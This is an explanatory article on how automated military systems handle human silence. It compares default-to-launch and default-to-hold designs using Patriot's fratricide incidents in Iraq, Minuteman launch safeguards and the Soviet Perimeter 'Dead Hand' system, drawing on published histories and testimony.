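# Default-to-launch and default-to-hold designs for human override of automated military responses

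## What an override default is and which two errors it trades

An override default is the rule for what an automated military system does when no human answers. Designers have to set this rule in advance for any machine that can detect an attack and begin the response by itself, because the people in charge may be dead, out of contact or too slow. Suppose a radar reports incoming missiles to two machines with the same software and weapons. Each alerts a duty officer and starts a clock. No one answers, and when the clock runs out, one machine fires and the other does nothing.

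The machine that fired has a default-to-launch design, in which the response proceeds unless a human stops it. Its officer could veto the response only during the veto window, the time between the announcement of an automatic response and its execution. The other machine has a default-to-hold design, in which the response does not proceed unless a human gives a positive command. An officer who is awake, informed and in contact can get either result from either machine, so the designs lead to different outcomes only when one of those conditions fails.

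Such a system can make two errors. A false launch is a response to an attack that has not taken place, and a missed response is a failure to respond to a real attack when the state meant to respond. The default determines which error can occur when nobody answers. Default-to-launch causes a false launch if the alarm is false, while default-to-hold causes a missed response if the attack is real. Neither default eliminates either error, because a false alarm can still fool an officer into ordering a launch, and an officer with a veto can still use it against a justified response.

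### What silence can do

Real systems are less tidy than this pair of machines, because silence can have an effect that falls between firing and doing nothing.

American bombers during the Cold War are a clear example of a default-to-hold design, because they would not attack without an order. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, described how they would take off on warning of an attack, fly north to set locations and circle there, waiting for a coded order. If no order came, they flew home.

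In other arrangements, silence transfers the power to launch to someone else, an effect known as authority transfer. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe Project Furtherance, an American plan of the 1960s that provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China "in the event the President has been killed or cannot be found". They treat it as a form of predelegation, in which subordinates receive authority in advance to use weapons in stated circumstances. The president's silence would have made other people's orders valid, but would not have fired any weapons by itself.

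Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has two operating modes, and in one of them it fires if the operator does nothing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had followed the system for more than 35 years, describes both. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it.

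| Effect of silence | Example | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | US bombers awaiting a coded order (as of 1985) | The bombers return to base |
| Transfers authority | Project Furtherance (United States, 1960s) | Commanders may carry out a nuclear response planned in advance |
| Releases the weapon | Patriot in automatic mode | The system fires at the target |

Authority transfer is hard to classify. It is default-to-hold in that the weapon still needs a human command, but the loss of one person allows more people to start a nuclear war. A dead-man design is a system that treats a human's silence as a signal, either to fire or to pass authority to someone else. The best-known example is Perimeter, the Soviet system that responds when the leadership goes silent. Patriot in automatic mode differs because a radar track triggers the engagement, and the operator's silence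 only allows it to proceed.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners faced the trade-off between the two errors long before anyone discussed it in terms of defaults. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) wrote that nuclear weapons must always be usable when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and must never go off by accident or without authorisation. War on the Rocks credits Peter Feaver, who studies civil-military relations at Duke University, with naming this tension the always/never dilemma.

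The dilemma is that steps that serve one demand often harm the other. Spreading launch authority among many commanders serves the "always" demand, because an enemy can no longer disarm the government by killing a few leaders. But each added commander might fire without good reason or, as Feaver puts it, while "confused in the fog of battle". Locks and codes stop a thief or a rogue officer, but they also stop a loyal officer who has lost the code. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", but the same unfired missile can fit either description, so the meaning of "safe" is itself in dispute.

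The "always/never" dilemma concerns whether weapons obey legitimate orders, while missed response and false launch concern whether the response fits the facts, so the two pairs do not match exactly. If a president believes a faulty warning and gives a valid order, the result is a false launch, even though the weapons worked when properly ordered ("always") and nobody acted without authority ("never"). A commander who fires at a real attacker without permission violates "never" without causing a false launch.

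Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians keep tighter control over nuclear weapons than over any others, and call the result a trilemma. They argue that predelegation favours "always" over both "never" and civilian control. Feaver thinks the right balance depends on the adversary and the technology, so no solution is best for all time. He wants governments to keep managing the problem rather than treat it as solved.

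Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how quickly an organisation can go from risking mistaken fire to risking a failure to fire. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, these incidents made up 18% of the system's engagements in the campaign. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile often arrives too soon to obtain permission, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule caused no missed response, which Hawley acknowledges was luck.

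### The stages of a nuclear launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors and links that a state uses to make and send its launch decisions. In simplified form, a launch has six stages.

1. **Sensor.** Warning sensors register what may be missiles in flight. In Carter's figures, a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and one from a submarine just off the coast about 10.
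2. **Assessment.** Duty officers and computers judge whether the signal is an attack.
3. **Decision.** The president, or whoever lawfully acts in the president's place, chooses whether and how to respond.
4. **Order.** The choice goes out as a short, encrypted message in a fixed format.
5. **Crew.** The people at the weapons check that the message is authentic and carry it out.
6. **Weapon.** The weapon itself must accept the command. Some weapons have carried locks that keep them inert without a code. American warheads also contain devices that block detonation unless the warhead undergoes the physical sequence of a real delivery, such as the right spin and change in altitude.

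Errors that enter early in the warning chain pass to later stages. In the summer of 1980, a faulty component in a data processor at the North American air defence headquarters began to generate warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Carter reports that the staff never came close to acting on them, because the signals changed erratically and the world was calm. An alarm on 9 November 1979 went further up the chain. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting a large Soviet attack, then a second confirming it, then a third reporting a false alarm. In both cases, staff caught the sensor or computer error during assessment. A default-to-launch rule placed directly after the sensor stage would have left them only the veto window to catch it.

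A default therefore applies to a particular stage, and one chain can contain several. The codes and detonation devices on a warhead are default-to-hold whatever the rules for leaders are. A designer who wants the response to survive the loss of the leadership can leave the weapon's locks in place and change the decision stage by issuing orders in advance, or can go further and replace the crew with a machine. The default can also change partway through the chain. Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s, was default-to-hold until a human authorized it to begin. After that it was close to default-to-launch because, in Hawley's description, the computer ran the battle mostly by itself.

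A crew that receives no message also cannot tell whether the president has decided against war, the president is dead, or the radio link has failed. Under default-to-hold, the crew does not need to know, because it should do nothing in each case. Carter calls this duty to wait for orders negative control ("Do not shoot until told") and contrasts it with positive control, the duty to respond reliably to authentic orders. A dead-man design needs a way to distinguish the causes of silence, because it must act on some and not on others.

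### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about automated weapons mostly uses another vocabulary, that of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) ties its three terms to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09:

- With a **human in the loop**, the weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected.
- With a **human on the loop**, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while operators monitor it and can halt it.
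- With a **human out of the loop**, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

In the strict sense, these terms do imply defaults. A human in the loop means default-to-hold for each target. A human on the loop means default-to-launch with a veto. A human out of the loop means default-to-launch with no veto, though the weapon holds until someone switches it on.

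Few people keep to the strict sense. The directive's 2023 text, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts weapons that an operator can override as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticises writers for routinely conflating the categories. The phrase that officials and critics argue over most, "human in the loop", appears nowhere in US defence policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the directive does not require one. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by deciding when and where to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. The wording may change, because a presidential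 memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports.

So saying that a system has a human in it doesn't specify the default. A Patriot crew sits at the same console in both modes, and only the mode determines what happens if they aren't paying attention. Hawley writes that the Army had long required "positive human control" without clearly defining it, and that in practice people treated little more than "a warm body" at the control station as enough. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also looked at Patriot after the Iraq campaign. SpaceNews reported that the board found most of the system's operation was autonomous and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

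The people in the system may not know the default either. After the Tornado incident, Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, which added a default-to-hold step to a default-to-launch system and gave commanders a second look before anything could fire. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account the officer meant only to prepare, but standby was the only thing keeping the system from firing, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18. Humans were involved at every step, but the officer did not know that the order to bring the launchers to ready was a command to fire.

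Nuclear policy has the same gap in its language. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds a broad but loose consensus among nuclear-armed states for keeping a human in the loop, but no agreed definitions. An arrangement like Project Furtherance could count as having a human in the loop, since a human commander would have given the order. A 2024 US statute uses a narrower phrase, "positive human actions", for carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. Default-to-launch is harder to reconcile with that phrase, because doing nothing is not a positive action.

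### Fast conventional weapons and the nuclear case

Designers have to choose a default wherever an attack could come faster than a person can respond. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets on their own to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, as long as the targets were not people. It set the opposite default for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If communications failed, those weapons were not allowed to select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. Feaver and Geers find similar pressure in cyber defence, where commanders may need authority in advance because an attack leaves no time to ask for it.

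Designers of air defences can argue that the two errors are comparable in size, since a false launch may kill an aircrew and a missed response may kill the people at the base under attack. They can also learn from experience, as they did with Patriot, because the losses are terrible but bearable. Neither is possible with nuclear retaliation. A false launch could start the war that the weapons exist to prevent, while a force that cannot retaliate may, according to deterrence theory, invite a first strike.

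Nuclear retaliation is therefore the main case for studying the two defaults. Its designs are also the best documented, thanks to decades of declassified papers, official testimony and scholarship, but the record is uneven. In *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) count nine nuclear-armed states whose command systems differ in technology and surrounding institutions and share no performance standards. Most researchers study these systems from outside and under heavy secrecy, so their claims have to be modest. The United States has released far more than most of these states, but Feaver and Geers note that the public does not know whether any predelegation of nuclear authority survives there.

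## Designs that hold fire unless a human gives the order

The American nuclear force is the best-documented default-to-hold system. In an early version from the late 1950s, bomber crews turned for home unless they received a coded order to proceed. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's long-range bombers, called this procedure "fail-safe". It let SAC send bombers up on an uncertain warning, because taking off did not commit anyone to war.

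The procedure worked because a bomber spends hours between take-off and attack. A ballistic missile cannot turn back after ignition, so its designers had to put every safeguard before that point. For Minuteman, the missile that SAC began to deploy in 1962, they also had to rely mostly on machinery for those safeguards. Each squadron had 50 missiles in unattended silos, connected by buried cables to five underground launch control centres with two officers in each. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a technical review of the design, compared a squadron to "one big digital computer". The committee thought the existing safety rules were inadequate for such a system because they mostly governed people's conduct.

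### From the president to the silo

Only the president can authorise a nuclear launch, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. Officers pass their assessment of an attack to the president over an emergency conference line. Bruce Blair estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that the president would then have at most 10 minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles. The Pentagon's command centre sends the crews a short coded launch order, known as an emergency action message, only if the president decides to fire.

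The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* sets out what a Minuteman crew would have done with the order during the Cold War. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force public affairs article, gives a similar account of the current missile, Minuteman III. Together they give this sequence:

1. An alarm sounds and the coded message arrives. Both officers check that it is authentic.
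2. They open a locked safe and each take a launch key.
3. The crew enables the missiles with a code. One officer compares this to cocking a pistol.
4. The two officers turn their keys at the same moment. In the Cold War control centre the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.
5. The key turn sends a "launch vote" to the missiles. A second vote must come from another control centre or from an aircraft.
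6. Gas generators push open the silo doors and the missiles leave. The crew's part takes less than five minutes.

A failure at any of the first five steps leaves the missile in its silo. The crew judges only whether the order is authentic, not whether the attack is real. The Fletcher committee wrote that for these officers "the well done job is doing nothing," and worried about how waiting for years to turn a switch on command would affect them.

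### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. If the crew receives the code only with the order to fire, a physical obstacle backs up the rule against firing without one.

A Minuteman missile does not respond to a key turn until the crew has sent an enable code. Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher and former Minuteman launch officer, writes that this lock offered almost no protection until 1977 because the code was eight zeroes, every crew knew it, and the launch checklist included a step to make sure the panel still showed it.

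The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeroes to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair replied with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 manual has the code switches set to eight zeroes "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering a different code. The 1978 checklist adds that step. The meaning of "normal conditions" is debatable, but SAC's official history for 1977 is stronger evidence. It records a programme to end each control centre's independent ability to launch by removing the enable code from the centre.

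Partly to save money, SAC wanted fewer crews working more frequent shifts, and it proposed to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. That would have undermined the rule that two people must always be present near nuclear weapons or their controls, so SAC needed a technical substitute. *In Silent Alert* (2013) describes a crew working this way. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that maintenance crews now visit the silos every year to change the missiles' launch codes, a job that can take up to 20 hours.

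Before 1977, Minuteman was default-to-hold mainly because its crews obeyed orders and one crew could not launch alone. After a change that year, even two crews who agreed to launch would have needed a code from higher command.

### Votes and vetoes

The requirement for two votes protects against a crew that acts without orders, but not against a mistaken president, because both crews act on the same valid message. Two crews also may not be fully independent. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of voting without an order, the chance of both doing so would be one in a million if they were independent. A shared cause, such as a convincing false message, could bring it back towards one in a thousand. The U.S. Air Force committee made a similar objection in 1961. It noted that hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts, so engineers should not assume that people in similar surroundings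 act independently.

Other crews could also object to a launch by using the inhibit switch in their control centre, which put the launch on hold. Safety rules required instant access to this switch, so crews normally left the plastic cover over their launch panel open, according to the University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*.

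If an inhibit command had been final, one disloyal officer could have disarmed 50 missiles. So in the 1961 design, a second launch command from a different centre started the countdown despite the inhibit command. Wiese reports that today, several control centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

The early inhibit command was also dangerous because it stopped the countdown without returning the missiles to their normal state, which required a visit to each silo. Until that visit, one launch command from another centre was enough to fire them. The committee called such a squadron "cocked" and expected its officers, who had just seen a launch ordered and stopped, to be "quite trigger happy". It recommended that the missiles reset themselves after a short delay.

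Equipment faults could also bring a missile partway to launch. Blair quotes a 1962 crew manual about an alarm that meant a missile had met about half the conditions for launch. One more error or malfunction could start the countdown. The manual told the crew to begin calibrating the missile, which would block a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, SAC could only send a security team to park its truck on the silo lid and hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open.

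### A six-hour veto window

The 1961 design made an exception to the two-vote rule. If an attack had destroyed four of a squadron's five control centres, no second crew would be left to vote. The designers therefore let a single centre launch the squadron after a six-hour delay. Any other centre still working could use that time to send an inhibit command.

This system held fire by default but included a veto window. The launch process could not begin until two officers turned their keys, but after that the launch would proceed unless another crew objected within six hours. The delay served to distinguish crews that were dead from crews that disagreed, since a living crew had time to object.

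The committee's report predates deployment, so it shows that engineers designed the timer but not that SAC put it into service. Minuteman III still had a single-vote capability as a backup decades later, which suggests that the idea survived in some form.

Boeing and John Bower of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, proposed a different solution. A lone vote would expire after about five minutes, so a single centre could not normally launch. If a crew believed it was the only survivor, it would send a status request to the rest of the squadron. If no other control centre replied, the missiles would accept that crew's next launch command without a second vote. This is close to authority transfer, although the crew would still have had to give the launch command.

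Unlike the rest of the early Minuteman system, one component released a lock when its signal was lost. The committee recommended a separate enabling link, in which each control centre sent its silos a continuous tone that kept the missiles safe. Stopping the tone armed them, and so would a cut cable. The engineers chose this deliberately, because if arming had required a tone, a single explosion that cut the cables around one control centre would have disabled ten missiles. The University of Arkansas Press account confirms that early Minuteman crews used such a tone and that removing it was the first step in a launch. A broken cable could not fire a missile by itself, because the missile still needed its launch votes.

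### The six-hourly prompt

Air Force Magazine reported that Minuteman crews today must also show they are still there by sending what amounts to a stand-down order every six hours. If they do not respond within ten minutes of being prompted, the missiles start monitoring for a launch command from an aircraft. To some readers this sounded like an American "dead hand", a machine that retaliates when its operators die.

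That reading was wrong, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains. A missed prompt removes the crew that failed to respond from the launch sequence and lets the missiles accept an outside command, but they still cannot launch without a valid code. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian quoted in the article, added that any other control centre can answer in that crew's place. A missed prompt leads to further inquiries, and command aircraft do not circle overhead by default, ready to send launch codes.

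The timings come from press reports, not a published manual, but Wiese supports the main point, describing a mode in which the missiles accept radio commands from an aircraft if their crews are out of action. The 1961 timer would have ended in a launch, whereas this one only enables the missiles to receive an order by radio. Silence changes how an order can reach the missiles, but the president still decides whether to launch, so this is not authority transfer in the usual sense.

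### Every link has to work

All these safeguards mean that a real attack may go unanswered. When several independent steps must all succeed, their probabilities multiply, so five steps that each work 98% of the time will all work only about 90% of the time.

US Strategic Command, which took over responsibility for the nuclear forces from SAC, measures part of this problem as Command and Control Procedures (CCP) reliability. This measure estimates how likely it is that a genuine launch order will reach the crews and that they will then do everything needed to carry it out. It covers everything from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon, including decoding, authentication and the operation of permissive action links. The measure appears in a June 2020 instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis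 of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction in detail.

The measure gives the chance that an order will work once someone has sent it. It leaves out the sensors, the assessment and the president's decision, so even a perfect score would not guarantee a response to an attack.

Strategic Command also leaves CCP reliability out of its main estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target. The Department of Defense gives the basic formula as:

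probability of arrival = weapon system reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability to penetrate

The three factors are the missile and warhead's chances of working, of surviving an enemy strike, and of getting past the defences. The formula assumes that the crew has received the order and carried it out. Hayes uses invented figures to show how much this assumption could matter. If a missile is 90% reliable but its crew has only an 85% chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, the combined reliability is 76.5%.

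Multiplying the separate probabilities that silos, cables and crews survive could mislead in wartime. An attack that destroys silos may also cut cables and kill crews, so these probabilities would probably fall together.

Strategic Command's definition of the measure and the armed services' reporting requirements are public, but the CCP figures, the number of tests behind them and their level of statistical confidence are classified. Under the instruction, flight tests should begin with a practice launch order where feasible. The radio link between command aircraft and silos is rated fully satisfactory at 99% connectivity and unacceptable below 96%. Each service may choose its own method of calculation, subject to Strategic Command's approval, so the figures are hard to compare even for someone with access to them.

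Peacetime performance is a weak guide to whether communications would work in a nuclear war. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that the command had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, but admitted that he could not explain effectively why the system worked so well. Contact can fail even in peacetime. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reported that a control centre lost contact with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes in 2010. In a nuclear war, aircraft would fly in and out of range, batteries would run down and explosions would disrupt radio signals. Carter argued in 1987 that a single probability of connection would mean little, because the probability would change as the attack went on.

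Hayes accepts Carter's argument and further suggests that these metrics could give commanders false confidence and make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The gap in the formula is real and could well make commanders overconfident. The effect on presidents is conjecture, since nothing in the instruction shows that any president has seen or relied on these figures.

### Backup routes for the order

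A backup route makes the order more likely to get through because only one route has to work. If the ground route succeeded 85% of the time and an independent airborne route 60% of the time, at least one of them would succeed 94% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the same attack can disable both.

The United States put its main backup command posts on aircraft. During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command kept one of its Looking Glass command aircraft flying at all times, and according to the National Park Service these aircraft could launch missiles. The E-6B Mercury now has that job. It can send launch commands directly to Minuteman silos through the Airborne Launch Control System, and can relay the president's orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews. The E-4B, a larger flying command centre, stands ready to take off within minutes, but unlike an aircraft already in the air, it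 needs enough warning to escape an attack.

SAC could also send launch orders by rocket. The Emergency Rocket Communications System, introduced in 1963, carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. The Air Force would have fired the rocket into space, where it would have broadcast a launch order to the missile fields below. The first version used Blue Scout rockets, and modified Minuteman missiles replaced them in 1968. The system went out of service after President George H. W. Bush ended the Cold War alert in 1991. The War Zone surmises that silos whose crews were dead could have received the broadcast and launched automatically, but a human would still have had to decide to send it.

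These backups made it more likely that a launch order would get through, but a person had to give the order. If everyone with the authority to do so were dead or out of contact, the missiles would stay in their silos even if the radios still worked. American planners tried to solve this problem with predelegation, which gave more people the authority to order a launch but still required one of them to do it.

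## Perimeter, the Soviet system that responds to a silent leadership

Soviet planners also worried that their missiles might survive an attack that killed everyone with the authority to launch them. They built Perimeter, a backup command system that looks for signs that the leadership is dead and then opens another route to retaliation. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand". Development began in 1974 and the first test took place in 1984, according to Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies heavily on a 2009 book by the journalist David Hoffman. An obituary of one of its engineers in West Hawaii Today (2012) says the system went on combat duty in 1985, while *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) cites the Russian defence ministry's website for a date of 1986.

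### Late warning and frail leaders

A state that detects incoming missiles early enough can fire its own before they land, a policy called launch on warning. The Soviet Union would have struggled to do this. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the United States had forward radars and satellites that gave its leaders at least several minutes to decide, while Soviet radars detected missiles too late. The satellites the Soviet Union later developed did little to change this. Podvig also noted on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project website (2019) that Soviet officers could not count on confirming an attack with two different types of sensor.

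In the late 1960s, a Soviet government commission recommended riding out an attack and retaliating with whatever weapons survived. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. However, someone had to be alive to give the order, and that order had to reach the surviving launchers.

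By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders had more reason to fear a decapitating strike, one meant to kill them or cut them off from their forces. Beudot points to the American Pershing II, a missile that could reach Moscow from Western Europe in about six minutes. The leaders were also in poor health. Konstantin Chernenko, in office during the 1984 test, spent much of his time in hospital. Even a leader well enough to decide might have found it hard. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button during a 1972 exercise, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

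In a 1993 interview for the Pentagon-funded study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles and related systems for more than 30 years, said that well-informed leaders doubted Soviet forces could absorb a strike and respond effectively. He said the basic Soviet position was therefore to strike first in a crisis. Podvig disagrees, holding that retaliation was the only mission of the strategic forces. On either view, the Soviet Union had a use for a command system that could outlast its leaders.

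### From activation to launch

According to Podvig, Soviet strategic forces physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order and gave a reserve command post permission to issue one under certain conditions. After an alarm, a duty officer at the General Staff, the top military command, would set up a conference call with the leaders, who would send the preliminary command from portable terminals called Cheget. In today's Russia, Ryabikhin writes, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one of these "nuclear briefcases", and at least two of them must send the code.

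Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, gave a different account of activation in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), in which the General Staff itself sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Blair added that the Russian and American militaries both held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack. If so, the political leaders' approval, much like the lock on Minuteman before 1977, was a rule that the generals followed and not a physical barrier.

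Once active, Perimeter monitors Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. Beudot, following Hoffman, lists the signs as seismic shock, light, radioactivity and a rise in air pressure. The system also checks whether its links to the leadership and the General Staff still work. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a duty crew. In a radio interview that The War Zone quotes, Hoffman said this crew was three officers in a deep, globe-shaped underground bunker who would have to decide whether to launch.

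The crew fires nuclear weapons indirectly, by launching command rockets that carry radio transmitters, as the American emergency rockets did. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets pass over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders straight to the missiles, whose own crews may be dead. Bypassing those crews also avoided a problem that had come up in exercises. Beudot notes that many officers who received a launch order called headquarters to confirm it, and nobody would have answered after a decapitating strike.

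On 13 November 1984, the Soviet military tested the sequence with real missiles. By Blair's account, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile flew from its silo to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart.

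With a crew in the bunker, the logic comes down to a short rule:

```
IF    the leadership has activated the system
AND   sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory
AND   the links to the leadership and the General Staff are dead
THEN  the duty crew may launch the command rockets

IF    the crew launches them
THEN  surviving missiles receive the order and fire
```

The crew receives authority only if all three conditions are met, so no single fault is enough. A broken cable without explosions does not give the crew authority, and neither does an accidental explosion while Moscow is still in contact. In normal times, even both together would not be enough, because nobody would have activated the system. All three conditions could still be met by mistake, but only through several failures at once.

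Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, according to an interview Podvig conducted in 2002. This target applied to the command system as a whole, and it does not show how safe the finished system was.

### Who or what decides

The word "automatic" can describe either the launching of missiles or the decision to launch them, and writers on Perimeter have often confused the two. Accounts broadly agree that missiles could leave their silos without any action by their local crews, but they disagree about whether a person in the bunker has to decide first. Podvig drew this distinction in 2006, when a reader of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2006) quoted a later article by Blair as evidence of an automatic system. Podvig replied that launching missiles without their crews had little or nothing to do with an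 automatic decision to retaliate.

Blair's 1993 article, however, also covered the launch decision. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". In his account, the equipment would detect the explosions and the loss of contact, then compose and transmit a launch order. Blair's information came from unnamed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. Those officials were well placed to confirm the missile flights, but tracking a missile does not show whether a person or a circuit gave the order. Unless the officials had other sources, their support is weakest on that disputed point.

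Colonel Valery Yarynich is the most important named witness because he worked on Perimeter. According to his obituary, he was assigned to perfect a troubled, "partially automatic" system. Beudot, quoting Hoffman's book, says Yarynich saw its human crew as a "last layer of sanity". He thought the officers might refuse to launch even during a nuclear attack, since there would be no point once half the world had been destroyed. He moved to a think tank in the General Staff after Perimeter went on duty, so he is a strong witness to the original design but a weaker one to any later changes.

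Hoffman's reconstruction agrees with Yarynich's account but is not fully independent of it, because Hoffman drew on Yarynich. Some of the most vivid details, such as the three officers and the globe-shaped bunker, trace back to Hoffman. Beudot places the bunker in the Ural Mountains, while Blair describes a radio bunker 40 miles south of Moscow. They may be describing different parts of the system, since Blair also mentions deep command posts under construction in the Urals.

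A fully automatic version reached the design stage. Surikov said that he and his subordinates designed one in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The head of his institute and the Communist Party official in charge of military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, apparently chief of the General Staff at the time, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov is the only source for who stopped it, and his account comes from his interviewer's notes.

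General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, separately supported the claim that someone stopped it. He told the same interview project that the Soviets had explored automatic systems and halted development because the systems were too dangerous and unreliable.

Yet Burr and Savranskaya, who summarised the project's interviews, report that several people said the automatic trigger was in service, for activation only in a crisis. They cite Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev, a party adviser on the defence industry, as well as Danilevich and Surikov, who both denied it. Korobushin therefore appears both as a witness to the trigger and as the general who had it rejected. Some of the conflict may come from loose wording, since "automatic trigger" could describe sensors that launch the rockets or sensors that only give the crew permission to launch them.

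The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated is a document from 1985. In it Oleg Belyakov, head of the party's military industry department, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the leadership would have activated in a crisis, had not received enough attention. Belyakov was writing after the successful test of Perimeter, and he would hardly have urged his superiors to consider something they already had. His complaint also fits Surikov's account that industry officials favoured the automatic trigger and generals resisted it. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the idea never had enough support among the leaders and that the command system never operated in this mode.

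The crew account is therefore better supported for the 1980s, though the system could have changed later. Podvig adds that how much freedom the crew has is unknown.

Russian officials have said little that settles who makes the decision. Ryabikhin reports that the defence ministry's website describes Perimeter as an automated complex for managing a massive retaliatory strike, but "automated" could describe either version. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that the system existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin also passes on an unconfirmed claim that artificial intelligence software runs the central part of the system. This claim deserves little weight, because he says that most of what people know about Perimeter comes from rumour.

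### A dead-man design with people in it

If the crew account is right, Perimeter is a dead-man design in which the leadership's silence transfers authority, as it did under Project Furtherance. The last step is default-to-hold, because the command rockets stay on the ground if the three officers do nothing. A doomsday machine would not need anyone to act. Slate noted that the one in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* would retaliate even if the leaders had second thoughts.

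According to Blair, Perimeter becomes default-to-launch once the General Staff activates it. Explosions combined with a loss of contact with the General Staff would then trigger a launch, which the General Staff could prevent by staying in contact.

A human crew may be less of a safeguard than it sounds. Hoffman thought that well-drilled officers "would naturally push the button" once they had completed their short checklist, while Yarynich hoped they would not. Both were guessing, since no crew has ever faced the choice.

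### How it could give leaders time

The main argument for Perimeter is that it lets a leader wait. Suppose an alarm reports incoming missiles a few minutes before they would land. Without a backup, the leader must either fire at once and risk launching on a false alarm, or wait and risk dying before giving the order. With Perimeter, the leader can activate the system and wait. If the alarm is false, no explosions follow and the crew never receives authority to launch. If it is real, the crew can retaliate after the leader is dead. Hoffman compared activation to pressing a button that says "I delegate this to somebody else".

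Podvig's description of the preliminary command supports this argument. He writes that because it was not a launch order, the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high". But the easier it is to activate Perimeter, the more likely it is to be active in a tense crisis, when only the other conditions would prevent an error from leaving the launch decision to the crew. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a nuclear crisis.

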